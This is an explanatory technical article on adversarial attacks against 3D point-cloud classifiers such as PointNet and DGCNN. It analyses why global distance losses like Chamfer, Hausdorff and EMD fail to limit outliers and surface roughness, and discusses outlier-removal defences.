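# Geometry-aware adversarial attacks on 3D point-cloud classifiers, and why global distance losses fail to constrain them

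## Point clouds, their classifiers and the search for a perturbation

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D points sampled from the surface of an object or a scene. In the simplest case, each point consists only of its x, y and z coordinates. A point-cloud classifier assigns the cloud a label, such as "chair" or "bottle". An adversarial attack searches for a perturbation, a set of small displacements of the points, that makes the classifier return a wrong label while a person would still recognize the same object. The altered cloud is called an adversarial point cloud. Researchers score an attack by its success rate, the share of originally correctly classified clouds for which it produces the intended wrong label.

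Most attacks keep the change small with a global distance loss, a penalty that measures the overall difference between the original and perturbed clouds as a single number. This penalty can stay low even when a few points stick out of the surface. Geometry-aware attacks therefore also constrain the surface around each point, for instance how sharply it bends. They mostly use the same classifiers, test data and search procedure as the attacks they try to improve on.

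Most 3D sensors produce point clouds directly. A LiDAR scanner times laser pulses to measure distance, a depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect records a distance for every pixel, and photogrammetry works out 3D positions from ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) named Waymo, Uber, Lyft and NVIDIA as companies using LiDAR clouds for self-driving cars, alongside radar and camera images. Robots also use point clouds to handle objects. The system in *Learning Category-Level Manipulation Tasks from Point Clouds with Dynamic Graph CNNs* (2022) takes in an object as a partial cloud, in the coordinates of the robot's camera. Many systems work on the raw points because turning them into a mesh, a surface made of joined triangles, takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable when the data are noisy (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *Dynamic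 Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*).

### From points to a label

One can list a cloud of n points in n! different orders, and the label ought to be the same for all of them. An ordinary neural network does not have this property. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, got it with a simple design:

$$f(S) = \gamma\left(\max_{x \in S} h(x)\right)$$

Here h is a small network that turns the coordinates of one point into 1,024 features. It treats every point separately and in the same way. For each feature, PointNet then keeps only the largest value across all the points. A last network, γ, turns these 1,024 maxima into a score for each class. The full version also has two auxiliary networks that align the points and their features beforehand. In a test on the same data, taking the maximum gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for averaging and 78.5% for a network that read the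 points as a sequence. Adding the alignment networks to the maximum version raised its accuracy to 89.2%.

Because PointNet takes the maximum of each feature across all points, a point influences the result only if it holds the largest value for at least one feature. Qi and colleagues call these the critical points, and there can be at most as many of them as there are features. Deleting any other point leaves the output unchanged, as does adding points that don't exceed an existing maximum. This explains why PointNet is so robust to accidental damage. When the experimenters removed half the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to remove.

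PointNet looks at each point alone until the very end, so it has no direct view of the local surface. DGCNN, the network of Wang and colleagues, adds one through a neighbour graph, which links each point to its k nearest points. For a point $x_i$ and a neighbour $x_j$ it computes features from two things, the position of the point and the offset to the neighbour:

$$e_{ijm} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\theta_m \cdot (x_j - x_i) + \phi_m \cdot x_i\right)$$

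The index m numbers the features, θ and φ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The point's new feature m is the largest $e_{ijm}$ among its neighbours. DGCNN does this four times, rebuilding the graph from the newest features each time. Points far apart on the object but on similar parts, such as an airplane's two wings, can thus become neighbours in the later layers. A final pooling step over all points and a few ordinary layers produce the label. Accuracy was 90.5% with k = 5, 92.9% with k = 20 and 92.4% with k = 40. PointNet++, a third common target of attacks, applies PointNet to small groups of nearby points and then to groups of those groups. It reached 90.7%.

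### The test data

Almost all the attacks are tested on ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models of objects in 40 classes. The standard split has 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. Experimenters usually spread 1,024 points evenly over each model's surface and scale the cloud to fit a ball of radius 1. The spacing between points gives a rough scale for judging reported distances. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 12.6, so each of 1,024 points has a patch about 0.11 across. Real objects differ, but a shift of 0.01 is well below that spacing, and a shift of 0.5 puts a point far from where it belongs. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a paper on defences, uses a unit cube instead, so its distances are not directly comparable.

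Some ModelNet40 classes, such as chair and stool, are hard even for people to tell apart. This makes an attack look stronger than it is, since classifying a perturbed chair as a stool is hardly an error. To check this effect, Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, selected 16 of the 40 classes that are easier to distinguish. Their main attack on PointNet succeeded on 90.1% of clouds with all 40 classes and on 74.2% with the 16.

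ShapeNetPart has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, with labels for 50 kinds of part, such as chair legs and cup handles. It was made for part labelling, but the 16 categories can also serve as class labels. ScanObjectNN is closer to real sensor data. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, describe it as 15,000 objects from scans of real interiors, with missing parts and, in some variants, bits of background. Their attack fooled PointNet on 91.7% of these scans and 89.4% of ModelNet40 clouds, so tidy CAD data are not the cause of the weakness.

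### Setting up the search

A tester begins by choosing the victim network and setting aside every cloud it already misclassifies. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. In a white-box attack, the tester has the network's structure and weights. Without them, the attack is black-box, and the tester must work from the network's answers or from a substitute network. Most work starts with the white-box case. It usually also assumes that the attacker can edit the points directly before the network receives them, which is more control than an attacker facing a real sensor would usually have. Liu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their paper on shape perturbations.

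Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, set the pattern that most later attacks follow. They adapted a well-known attack on image classifiers by Carlini and Wagner, often written C&W, and minimised a sum:

$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') + \lambda\, D(x, x')$$

The clean cloud is x and the altered one x'. The term f is large while the network still gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view, D is the distance between the clouds, and λ sets how much distance costs. The alternative is a hard bound:

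$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

J is the network's training loss for the true label y, so making it large makes the network wrong, and ε is a fixed budget of distance. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, treat the two forms as equivalent. For a single cloud, a well-chosen λ has much the same effect as ε, but the results have to be interpreted differently. A hard bound gives every cloud the same budget, so the natural measure is how often the attack succeeds within it. With a penalty, the distance varies from cloud to cloud and the search can nearly always succeed by going further, so a 100% success rate means little unless the distances are reported too.

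Either way the search itself is a loop:

1. Run the current cloud through the network and compute the objective.
2. Work out the gradient of the objective for each of the 3,072 coordinates (1,024 points times three). This is the same calculation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.
3. Move every point a small step in the direction that improves the objective.
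4. If there is a hard bound, bring the cloud back inside it.
5. Repeat, often for hundreds of rounds, and keep the least altered cloud that fools the network.

With a penalty, a second loop is needed around this one to search for λ, because nobody knows the right value in advance. If λ is too small, the damage becomes obvious, and if it is too large, the points hardly move and the attack fails. Xiang and colleagues used a ten-step binary search, raising λ after a success to pull the points closer to their original positions and lowering it after a failure. Ten steps narrow the range about a thousandfold, but they require running the whole attack ten times per cloud. Comparing code can be confusing because Zhou and colleagues write the same attack with the weight on the misclassification term, so raising it has the opposite effect.

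The choice of f matters more than it may seem. Xiang and colleagues used a margin loss. Let $Z_i$ be the network's raw score for class i and t the target class:

$$f(x') = \max\left(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\right)$$

This loss measures how far the highest-scoring other class leads the target class. Once the target leads, the loss and its gradient are zero, and only the distance penalty still moves the points. It pulls them back until the target's lead has almost vanished, so the attack tends to settle just across the decision boundary. Some versions let the loss fall to a set negative value, so that the target must lead by a margin.

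Wen and colleagues preferred cross-entropy, the usual training loss, applied to the target class:

$$-\log \frac{e^{Z_t(x')}}{\sum_i e^{Z_i(x')}}$$

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. With just two classes, when the target trails by 3, the margin loss is 3 and the cross-entropy is nearly the same, at about 3.05. When the target leads by 0.1, the margin loss is 0 but the cross-entropy is still 0.64, and it falls to 0.05 only when the lead reaches 3. A search using cross-entropy therefore keeps moving the points after the classifier has been fooled, towards a more confident mistake that should survive small disturbances better. Wen and colleagues concede that without their extra constraints on the surface, this loss would produce changes that people clearly see. When one attack uses cross-entropy and its rival uses the margin loss, part of any difference in strength may come from the loss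 rather than the geometry.

### Moving, adding and deleting points

Xiang and colleagues tried two ways of changing a cloud. The first was to move its existing points, measuring the change by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared displacements. They took 25 test clouds from each of ten ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet misclassify each cloud as each of the other nine classes, for 2,250 attacks in all. Every attack succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 0.30. If all 1,024 points moved the same distance, each would move by less than 0.01.

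They also added points, which is impossible in an image of fixed size. Searching all of space for good positions is impractical, so they placed the new points on top of critical points and let the search shift them from there. To keep the added points near the object, they penalised either the Chamfer distance, which averages each point's distance to the other cloud, or the Hausdorff distance, which takes the largest. Both versions always succeeded, with averages of about 51 and 88 added points respectively, but the Chamfer version left more obvious outliers. They also tried attaching compact balls of points. One ball was enough in 78.8% of cases and three in 99.3%. Adding three miniature airplanes near the object, to imitate small drones, worked in 97.3% of cases. These balls and airplanes are noticeable, but they were meant to look like harmless objects nearby.

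Kim and colleagues use the fact that duplicating values does not change their maximum for the same purpose. Adding exact copies of some points to a cloud therefore leaves PointNet's output unchanged, and it also keeps both the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances at zero. The search can then move the copies and leave the original cloud intact.

Xiang and colleagues ruled out deletion so that the points would still cover the object. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) allowed it in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, arguing that real sensors often lose points when one object hides another. Their method estimates how much the score of the true class depends on each critical point, deletes the most important one and then estimates again, since another point now holds the maximum. The one-way Chamfer distance they used can't limit this attack, because the remaining points don't move and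 the distance stays at zero however many points are deleted. They capped the number of deletions instead.

Moving points is the most common choice, and the rest of the matter here concerns it unless otherwise stated.

### Why a few points travel so far

When the limit is weak, the search tends to produce outliers, points that sit visibly off the surface. One reason is that PointNet pools its features by taking a maximum. Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient at this pooling layer is non-zero only at the critical points, the ones that supply the maximum values, so it gives no direction for moving the others. Moving one critical point can also do a lot of damage, because a single point can in principle set every pooled feature. If PointNet averaged its features instead, one point in 1,024 would supply only about a thousandth of each. The review *deep learning on 3D point clouds* (2020)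 calls the principle "winner-take-all" and links it to PointNet's susceptibility to targeted attacks.

Under an L2 limit on the whole cloud, the most efficient step moves each point in proportion to its gradient, so a point with a very large gradient moves far. An L2 budget of 1 allows all 1,024 points to move by 0.03 each, or one point to move by 1, the full radius of the ball, while the rest stay still. Pixels in an image are more constrained, because each has a fixed position and a value that can only range from black to white.

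Liu and colleagues in effect tested this explanation in their paper on extending image attacks to point clouds. One version of their attack scaled the step by the gradient of the whole cloud. Another moved every point by the same distance and let only the directions differ. They report that the whole-cloud version can create outliers and the equal-step version does not. On PointNet with all 40 classes, the whole-cloud version succeeded 90.1% of the time and the equal-step version 88.1%. With the 16 distinctive classes the gap was wider, at 74.2% against 64.5%. Outliers therefore help the attacker somewhat, but most of the attack's success does not depend on them. The L2 norm does not reveal the outliers either, since on the 16 classes it averaged 0.6 for the whole-cloud version and 0.7 for the equal-step version.

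In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) ranked the points by their influence on the label and moved only the most influential one. This fooled PointNet on 98.7% of ModelNet40 clouds, which makes the attack an excellent demonstration of how PointNet works. On average, the moved point ended up 0.85 from the nearest point of the original cloud, in a space where each axis runs from −1 to 1. Tan and Kotthaus consider this acceptable because it is a quarter of the range along each axis. It is hard to believe that people would overlook the change, since a lone point that far from a bottle is plainly not part of the bottle. The attack also fooled DGCNN on 90.9% of clouds and PointNet++ on 99.1%, but it had to move the point about 1.7 and 16 units respectively, which put it outside the unit ball.

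Ordinary attacks move many points. When Kim and colleagues reran the attack of Xiang and colleagues in untargeted form, it shifted 967 of the 1,024 points on average and often produced obvious outliers. The set of critical points probably keeps changing as points move, so most points are pushed at some stage. Typically, nearly all the points shift slightly and a handful shift a lot. Kim and colleagues added a penalty on the number of moved points, which reduced the figure to 36, with 89.4% success on PointNet. About half of those were critical points, and 80% were either critical points or among the five nearest neighbours of one, although nothing in the method directed the search towards them. The attack was less effective on DGCNN, where it moved 107 points and had a 62.2% success rate.

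This is consistent with PointNet's robustness to random damage, because random noise seldom changes the critical points much, while the attack targets them. Taking the maximum also helps the defender a little. Liu and colleagues observe that points that do not supply a maximum receive no gradient, so the attack leaves them roughly in place. Once the outliers are removed, these points can supply the maxima and still represent the shape.

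### Noise in a picture and spikes on a surface

The idea of keeping a perturbation small by limiting one distance comes from research on images, where it works well. Hardly anyone notices when every pixel of a photograph changes by a tiny, random-looking amount. Wen and colleagues argue that this is because of how people see pictures. The strong patterns of texture, shading and colour in a photograph hide faint noise that varies from pixel to pixel. A bare point cloud has none of these patterns, so a viewer relies on depth and outline alone, and a point that leaves the surface disturbs both. Noise that varies independently from point to point therefore shows on a shape as roughness or spikes.

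In support, they cite perception studies in which outlines were the most important cue to an object's shape, while shading, texture and motion added only a little. They also cite an experiment in which art gallery visitors preferred gently curved shapes to pointed ones, but this evidence is weaker and less direct because it concerns what people like rather than what they notice. The spacing of the points also limits the argument. Uniform sampling of a smooth object still leaves gaps and irregularities, and a shift much smaller than the gaps may be hard to see among them. How visible a change is depends on whether people see separate points or a surface reconstructed from them.

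### Surface terms and outlier removal

Constraints on the surface are described in terms of its tangent planes, normals and curvature. If a flat sheet of card touches a ball at one point, the card lies in the tangent plane at that point, and a pin stuck straight through the card there points along the normal. Curvature is how quickly the normal turns as one moves along the surface. It is zero on a table top and high at the rim of a cup.

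A point cloud comes without normals or tangent planes, so one has to estimate them from the neighbour graph. Wen and colleagues take the k nearest neighbours of a point and find the direction in which they spread out least, which is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of the neighbours' 3 × 3 covariance matrix. That direction serves as the normal, and the two directions of greater spread define the tangent plane. The estimate is good on smooth stretches but poor at sharp edges, where the neighbours lie on two different faces.

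The surface normal at a point lets us split any displacement of that point into two components. The normal component moves the point outward or inward from the surface, which changes the shape. The tangential component moves it along the surface, which mostly changes where the samples lie. An L2 norm weights both components equally, though a viewer is far more likely to notice the normal one.

Statistical outlier removal, or SOR, also works from nearest neighbours. Zhou and colleagues, who credit the method to Rusu and colleagues, use it as the first stage of their defence. For each point it computes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

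$$d_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{knn}(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

SOR then takes the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation σ of the $d_i$ values over the whole cloud, and deletes every point for which $d_i$ exceeds $\bar d + \alpha\sigma$. If the mean is 0.06, the standard deviation is 0.02 and α is 1, the threshold is 0.08. A point 0.3 off the surface has no neighbour closer than that, so SOR deletes it. A point that has shifted by 0.01 almost certainly stays. The settings vary between papers. Liu and colleagues used ten neighbours and one standard deviation, and their SOR lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 2.6%.

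SOR also helps the defender because deleting a point is an abrupt step, and an attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through it. Several stronger defences build on SOR, including DUP-Net and IF-Defense, the two that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) describes in most detail. Both run SOR first and then restore a dense or smooth cloud. Engineers also often use SOR to clean up scans before further processing, as *Risk-optimized Outlier Removal for Robust 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) notes, so an attack that depends on stray points may fail even against a system whose builders never considered attacks. However, SOR removes points based on how isolated they are. When a clump of points moves together, the points keep their close neighbours, so SOR does not remove them.

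## What global distances measure and what they miss

Most attacks measure the distance between the clean cloud x and the altered cloud x' with the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm, Chamfer distance or Hausdorff distance. Researchers who train 3D shape generators also use the earth mover's distance, which is stricter in some ways and much slower to compute. Each of these distances can give very different changes the same score, and an attack's search will end at whichever of those changes fools the classifier.

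### Five definitions

When an attack only moves points, the tester knows where each one started. Let $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ be the displacement of point i. The two norms are

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest distance that any point moves. Some code instead uses the largest change in any one coordinate, which lets a point move up to √3 times the stated bound. Both norms compare each point with its own starting position, so they can't handle added or deleted points. They also don't measure the direction in which a point moves or how its neighbours move.

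Chamfer distance needs no record of which point came from where. A common form averages the squared nearest-point distances in both directions:

$$D_C(x, x') = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_i \min_j \lVert x'_i - x_j \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \min_i \lVert x_j - x'_i \rVert^2$$

The survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) traces the idea to the comparison of outlines and edge maps in flat images, and credits Fan, Su and Guibas (2016), in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction*, with making it popular for point clouds. They wanted a training loss that was differentiable, quick to compute and robust to a few stray points, so they passed over Hausdorff distance, which lacks that robustness. Robustness to stray points suits a network that reconstructs shapes from photographs, but it is a drawback in an attack, where the tester wants to limit those points.

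Xiang and colleagues call Chamfer a "measurement" because it breaks the triangle inequality and so isn't strictly a distance. For three one-point clouds at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the Chamfer distance is 2 between neighboring clouds but 8 between the first and the third. Several small steps can therefore produce a larger Chamfer distance than the sum of their separate distances.

Hausdorff distance replaces the averages with a maximum. In the standard form, which *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* (2025) gives, it is

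$$D_H(x, x') = \max\left\{\max_i \min_j \lVert x'_i - x_j \rVert,\; \max_j \min_i \lVert x_j - x'_i \rVert\right\}$$

The earth mover's distance, or EMD, pairs off the points of two equally large clouds, one to one, in whichever way makes the total distance smallest:

$$D_E(x, x') = \min_{\phi} \sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_{\phi(i)} \rVert$$

Here φ is the pairing. Because every point must have its own partner, crowding many points into one place increases EMD. In Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, any number of points can share one nearest neighbour, so density has little effect. EMD uses the pairing with the smallest total distance, which may not be the true one. None of the five distances uses the neighbour graph or the surface normals.

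### Four changes to a flat patch

Suppose the clean cloud is a flat square grid of 32 by 32 points with a spacing of 0.04, like the top of a table. It has 1,024 points, the usual number, and at 1.24 along each side it fits inside a ball of radius 1. Consider four ways of altering it:

- A, the spike: one point in the interior rises by 0.45.
- B, the egg box: every point moves 0.01 along the normal, alternately up and down like the squares of a chessboard.
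- C, the lift: every point moves 0.01 up.
- D, the slide: every point moves 0.01 sideways, along a row of the grid.

For the spike, the raised point is 0.45 from the nearest clean point, which is its original position. The squared distance is 0.2025, which divided by 1,024 gives 0.000198. In the other direction, the original position is 0.04 from the nearest remaining point, which adds 0.0016/1,024, or less than 0.000002. The total is 0.000199.

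In the egg box, the lift and the slide, every point moves 0.01 and ends up at least 0.03 from any other clean point. The average squared distance is 0.0001 in each direction, so the Chamfer distance is 0.0002. All four changes therefore have practically the same Chamfer distance.

The L2 norm is 0.45 for the spike and √1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32 for the other three. The L-infinity norm and Hausdorff distance are both 0.45 for the spike and 0.01 for the other three. EMD is 0.45 for the spike, where only one point has to move, and 1,024 × 0.01 = 10.24 for the other three, since no pairing puts any point closer than 0.01 to its partner.

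| Change | L2 | L-infinity | Chamfer | Hausdorff | EMD | Steepest link between grid neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, spike | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 85° |
| B, egg box | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 10.24 | 27° |
| C, lift | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 10.24 | 0° |
| D, slide | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 10.24 | 0° |

Only the last column describes the surface. Neighbours in the egg box differ in height by 0.02 over a horizontal distance of 0.04, so the link between them tilts by arctan(0.02/0.04), about 27 degrees. The lift and the slide leave the patch flat, yet each of the five distances has the same value for them as for the egg box. EMD is about 23 times as large for the lift as for the spike, even though the lift leaves the shape unchanged.

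Sliding the patch further shows that the Chamfer distance does not track individual points. It rises to 0.0008 at a shift of 0.02, then falls to 0.00025 at 0.03. At 0.04, one full grid step, it is 0.0001, half its value at 0.01. Nearly every point now sits where its neighbour used to be, so only the 32 points along each of two edges contribute to the distance. The L2 norm, which compares each point with its own original position, has grown to 1.28.

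In real attacks, points seem to move far along the surface while Chamfer distance stays small. *Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports results for several attacks on PointNet, using 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds. The attack of Wen and colleagues, which uses Chamfer and Hausdorff terms but no norm, had an average L2 norm of 4.49, or 0.14 per point if spread evenly. Its Chamfer distance of 0.00048 corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.02 to the nearest clean point, so many points had probably moved along the surface into one another's places. Against DGCNN the same calculation gives 0.61 per point, which is so large in a ball of radius 1 that the comparison may have matched points in the wrong order. *Eidos* does report, though, that these clouds look wrong because the points are unevenly distributed, which neither Chamfer nor Hausdorff distance does much to prevent.

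### One name, many formulas

Papers use the name "Chamfer distance" for several formulas. Fan and colleagues add up the squared distances in both directions, while Wen and colleagues average them. Xiang and colleagues also average the squares, but only from the altered cloud to the clean one. They left the clean-to-altered direction out of their Hausdorff distance because their attack only added points, without moving the originals. Zhang and colleagues keep the one-sided forms in *Eidos*, although that reason doesn't apply there because their attack moves points.

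Definitions vary even more outside the literature on attacks. *On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* (2026) sums unsquared distances in both directions. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) averages the unsquared distances in each direction and takes half the sum of the two averages. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) uses the root mean square of the distances in one direction. Feng and Woodruff (2026), in *Fast Approximate $\ell_p$ Chamfer Distance via Lopsided Embeddings and Structured JL*, sum unsquared distances in one direction.

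The next table applies these formulas to the spike and the lift. The one-sided versions run from the altered cloud to the clean one.

| Formula | Example of use | A, spike | C, lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, both directions, sum | Fan and colleagues | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| Squared, both directions, averages | Wen and colleagues | 0.000199 | 0.0002 |
| Squared, one direction, average | Xiang and colleagues | 0.000198 | 0.0001 |
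| Root of the average square, one direction | *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| Unsquared, both directions, sum | *On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* | 0.49 | 20.48 |
| Unsquared, half the sum of both averages | *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* | 0.00024 | 0.01 |
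| Unsquared, one direction, sum | Feng and Woodruff | 0.45 | 10.24 |

Depending on the formula, the same lift scores from 0.0001 to 20.48, a factor of about 200,000. Rescaling can't fix this, because the formulas also rank the spike and the lift differently. The two score the same with squared distances measured in both directions. With squared distances measured in one direction, the spike scores twice as high as the lift, and with unsquared distances measured in both directions, it scores about 42 times lower.

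The one-sided form also has a serious flaw because it ignores clean positions that an attack leaves empty. If an attack moves every second column of the grid onto the column beside it, half the positions are empty and the other half hold two points each. Every altered point still lies exactly on a clean one, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances from altered points to clean ones are both zero. They would still be zero if all 1,024 points sat on a single clean point. The distance from clean points to altered ones does detect the change, with an average squared value of 0.0008 for the half-empty grid.

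The Chamfer formula printed in a paper does not always match the paper's description or results. *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geometry* gives an unsquared formula but describes it as an average of squared distances. *Density-aware Chamfer Distance as a Comprehensive Metric for Point Cloud Completion* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) also omits the square, but attributes some of Chamfer's faults to squaring. *Learning Representations and Generative Models for 3D Point Clouds* (Achlioptas, Diamanti and colleagues, 2017) defines a sum of squared distances but reports 0.0003 between two random samplings of the same shapes with 2,048 points each. If that were a sum, typical nearest points would be only about 0.0003 apart, which is far too close for random samples, so the figure must be an average.

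Hausdorff distance and the L2 norm have the same problem on a smaller scale. Xiang et al., Wen et al. and Zhang et al. (in *Eidos*) all use a one-sided, squared Hausdorff distance, so a value of 0.01 means that the farthest point is 0.1 from the other cloud, rather than 0.01 as in the standard form. Wen et al. describe the L2 constraint in Xiang et al.'s attack as a limit on each point, but Xiang et al.'s formula sums over the whole cloud. For 1,024 points, a limit of 0.01 per point permits a whole-cloud norm of up to 0.32.

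A tester can check what a distance function computes by running it on a point cloud and a copy shifted by 0.01. Anyone comparing published distances needs to account for the formula, the number of points, the scale of the object and any multiplier used in the table. Chamfer distances in many tables are multiplied by 10,000.

### Outliers and roughness

Wen and colleagues say that a small share of outliers raises Chamfer distance only negligibly, while Wu and colleagues object that squaring lets the worst points dominate. Both effects are real, because squaring magnifies a long distance and averaging divides it by the number of points. An outlier's effect therefore depends on how many points there are. On the grid, one point has to rise by 0.45 to increase Chamfer distance as much as moving all 1,024 points by 0.01. In a cloud of 10,000 points, it would have to rise by about 1.4 for the same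 increase. Without squaring, the single point on the 1,024-point grid would have to travel about 20 units, ten times the width of the ball that holds the object.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports their side of the argument for clouds of 1,024 points. Their attack penalises Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and a mismatch in local curvature, and they removed each penalty in turn. Every version fooled PointNet on all the clouds. They then applied statistical outlier removal (SOR), set to delete 1% of the points, and classified each altered cloud again. With all three penalties, 83.5% of the attacks still worked, compared with 82.2% without the Chamfer penalty and 24.5% without the Hausdorff penalty. A measure of the roughest spot on the surface rose from 0.097 to 0.102 without Chamfer and to 0.159 without Hausdorff. Both tests mainly detect outliers, so they provide little information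 about milder roughness across the whole surface.

In *Eidos*, Zhang and colleagues attacked PointNet while minimising one distance at a time. The attack succeeded on every point cloud, whichever distance they minimised.

| What the attack minimised | L2 norm | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Curvature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.071 | 0.000061 | 0.0141 | 0.0012 |
| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.000037 | 0.0093 | 0.0016 |
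| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 0.000158 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
| Curvature mismatch | 0.726 | 0.000347 | 0.0507 | 0.0020 |

Minimising Hausdorff distance brought the worst point much closer to the original but produced the largest curvature mismatch of the four. This is expected because Hausdorff distance is a maximum, so once the worst point has moved some distance, all the others can move just as far in any direction without increasing it. Minimising curvature mismatch alone gave by far the largest Hausdorff distance. Combining the penalties gave a compromise that wasn't the best on every measure. Surprisingly, the plain L2 norm gave a lower curvature mismatch than the attack that targeted curvature, probably because it found a much smaller change overall. However, a few clouds needed an L2 norm of around 2, so the average of 0.071 understates how much some clouds had to change.

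The difference between neighbouring displacements, $\delta_i - \delta_j$, has length 0.02 for every pair of grid neighbours in the egg box, and zero in the lift and the slide. The norms depend only on the length of each $\delta_i$, and the nearest-point distances depend only on gaps between the two clouds. On this grid those quantities are identical, point by point, for all three changes, so squaring, summing, averaging or taking the maximum gives the same result for each change. To tell these changes apart, a penalty has to compare neighbours in some way, for example through curvature.

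### Better distances

Mathematicians and computer scientists have known about Chamfer's weaknesses for some time, mostly from work on generating and completing shapes. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Point-set Distances for Learning Representations of 3D Point Clouds*, prove a one-way relation between Chamfer distance and EMD. For two clouds of equal size within a region of diameter K,

$$D_C \le 2K\, D_E$$

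The proof compares each point's nearest neighbour in the other cloud with its partner in the EMD pairing. The nearest neighbour is never further away than the partner, and no distance in the region exceeds K, so the squared distance to the nearest neighbour is at most K times the distance to the partner. Summing over both clouds gives the result. Nguyen and colleagues define Chamfer with averages but use sums in the proof. The result still holds because the averages are smaller than the sums.

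A small EMD therefore guarantees a small Chamfer distance, but a small Chamfer distance does not guarantee a small EMD. Suppose one cloud has 1,023 points at one location and a single point 1 unit away, and a second cloud has the same two locations with the counts swapped. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances between them are zero in both directions, but the EMD is 1,022 because that many points have to move 1 unit.

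Achlioptas and colleagues found this problem in practice and named it "Chamfer's blindness". They trained several networks to generate chairs. One of them piled up points where most chairs have a seat and scattered only a few elsewhere. Its average Chamfer distance from the closest real chairs was 0.0020, in the middle of the better networks' range of 0.0018 to 0.0023, but its EMD was 0.123, compared with 0.065 to 0.079 for the others. The dense seat made one of Chamfer's two averages very small, and the few scattered points kept the other moderate.

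EMD is better than Chamfer distance in some respects and worse in others. Fan and colleagues looked for the shape with the lowest average distance to a family of shapes that all contain a bar, half of them with a disk beside it. The best shape under Chamfer distance kept the bar and put some points where the disk might be. The best shape under EMD was considerably distorted. In their reconstructions, EMD gave more compact objects but sometimes shrank small details. Wu and colleagues found a similar conflict in networks that complete partial scans. Training one network with EMD instead of Chamfer distance cut its EMD from 5.27 to 3.62, in the units of their table, but raised its Chamfer distance from 6.09 to 7.87. In their timings EMD was also roughly 30 times slower, a serious drawback for an attack that may have to evaluate the distance thousands of times per cloud.

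Their own repair, density-aware Chamfer distance, keeps the nearest-point search but changes what each point contributes:

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\, e^{-\alpha d^2}$$

Here d is the distance to the nearest point in the other cloud, m is the number of points that share that nearest point, and α sets the sensitivity. The final value is the mean of the two clouds' averages and lies between 0 and 1. The paper's main formula uses d, but the gradient and the appendix use d². Wu and colleagues set α to 1,000 for evaluation. When they trained the scan-completion network with this distance and a smaller α, it did slightly better than the Chamfer version on all three measures.

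The repair works for density. The half-empty grid scores at least 0.25 with α at 1,000, since two altered points share each clean point. But the new distance still can't distinguish between the egg box, the lift and the slide, which all score 0.095, and the spike scores only about 0.001. Because no point can contribute more than 1 before averaging, the new distance penalizes an outlier less than the old one did, relative to small movements of the whole cloud. Wu and colleagues added this cap deliberately, to stop a few bad points from dominating the comparison of reconstructions, but in an attack it would mostly encourage spikes.

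Nguyen and colleagues recommend a different substitute, the sliced Wasserstein distance. The method projects both clouds onto a line, sorts the points and pairs them in order, which minimizes the total distance between pairs in one dimension. It then averages the result over many directions, and about 100 were enough in their experiments. Computation time grows roughly as n log n, against n³ for exact EMD. In one demonstration, they turned a sphere into a chair in 1,000 steps with this distance and 50,000 with Chamfer.

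On the grid, however, the sliced version is worse than the others at separating the egg box from the flat patches. With averages instead of sums, it gives 0.005 for both the lift and the slide, and less for the egg box. Along a slanting line, points that moved up and points that moved down can swap places in the sorted order, so part of their movement cancels out. A search under this penalty would therefore slightly favor roughening the surface.

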